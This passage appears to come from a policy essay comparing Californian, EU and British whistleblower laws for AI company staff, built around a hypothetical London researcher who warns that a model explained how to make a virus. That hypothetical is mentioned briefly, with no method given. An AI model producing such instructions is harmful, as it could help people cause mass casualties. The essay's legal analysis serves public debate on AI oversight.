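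In a London lecture, Sarah Wynn-Williams, the former Facebook director whom Meta had stopped from promoting her memoir, asked Burnham to make the ban retrospective and extend it so that AI insiders could speak. She argued that "the people who know are on the inside" (*Meta Whistleblower Wynn-Williams on UK NDA Ban*, Bot Mutiny, 2026, relaying the Guardian's report). DeepMind's current staff would need both changes, since the ban covers neither their existing contracts nor warnings about AI.

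### The London researcher's warning under each law

| Measure | Does it cover this researcher? | Does it protect the newspaper interview? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not, because American states' employment laws rarely protect people working abroad | No, only reports to officials or inside the company |
| EU whistleblower directive | No, if English law governs the contract | For staff it covers, yes, if they suspect a breach of the AI Act and meet the conditions for going public |
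| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Probably not, for the same reason as SB 53 | No, only reports to the government or inside the company |
| British ban on silence terms (due January 2027) | Only for agreements signed after it starts | No, only speech about harassment or discrimination |
| Employment Rights Act 1996 | Yes | Possibly, if the warning contains enough information and meets the conditions for going public |

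The researcher's best protection is therefore a British law that was already in force when the 2024 letter appeared.

### Should regulators hear a warning before the public does?

California's legislators said they kept employees' reports out of public records because the reports may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". In the virus case, the best evidence might be a transcript of the model explaining how to make the virus, and a newspaper that printed it would spread the instructions. A regulator could read the transcript in private, ask Google for its test results and find out whether the researcher had misunderstood something, so a false alarm would do little harm.

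This argument depends on having a regulator that can act. Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise to judge the transcript, but the Commons committee stresses that the institute is not a regulator and that companies give it access voluntarily. The committee also found that the government lacks powers to restrict or halt the release of a model. It may also be unclear which regulator a researcher should go to first. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found many British regulators with some responsibility for AI harms but none that coordinates them.

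California's attorney general can punish breaches of SB 53. If a danger breaks no law, the Act still protects staff who report it, but it doesn't let the attorney general stop the product. The attorney general may pass the warning to the legislature, the governor or another agency, but doesn't have to. The report is exempt from the state's public records law, and the annual summaries that begin in 2027 will contain only anonymised totals, so the public might never learn of a serious warning.

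The EU's AI Office is better placed, since in August 2026 it gained formal powers to investigate and enforce. It still prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Discussion is a sensible way to settle an unclear rule, but it could be too slow when millions of people are already using a dangerous model.

Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that the law should protect a warning regardless of who receives it, because American workers can lose protection by warning the wrong person. This is a problem for researchers, who know far more about models than about the powers of government agencies. But a rule that completely ignored who received the warning would also protect someone who posted the virus transcript online.

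The EU directive offers a better compromise, with a deadline for the regulator and an exception when the regulator is unlikely to deal with the problem. Its main weakness is that it applies only to breaches of law. When a product is dangerous but lawful, a regulator may have no rule to enforce. The remedy may then be a new law, which legislators and voters can't ask for if only the regulator has heard the warning.

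Lawmakers could also treat opinions and documents differently. For example, they could protect a researcher who publicly calls Google's tests too easy, but require the researcher to take the transcript to a regulator before making it public.
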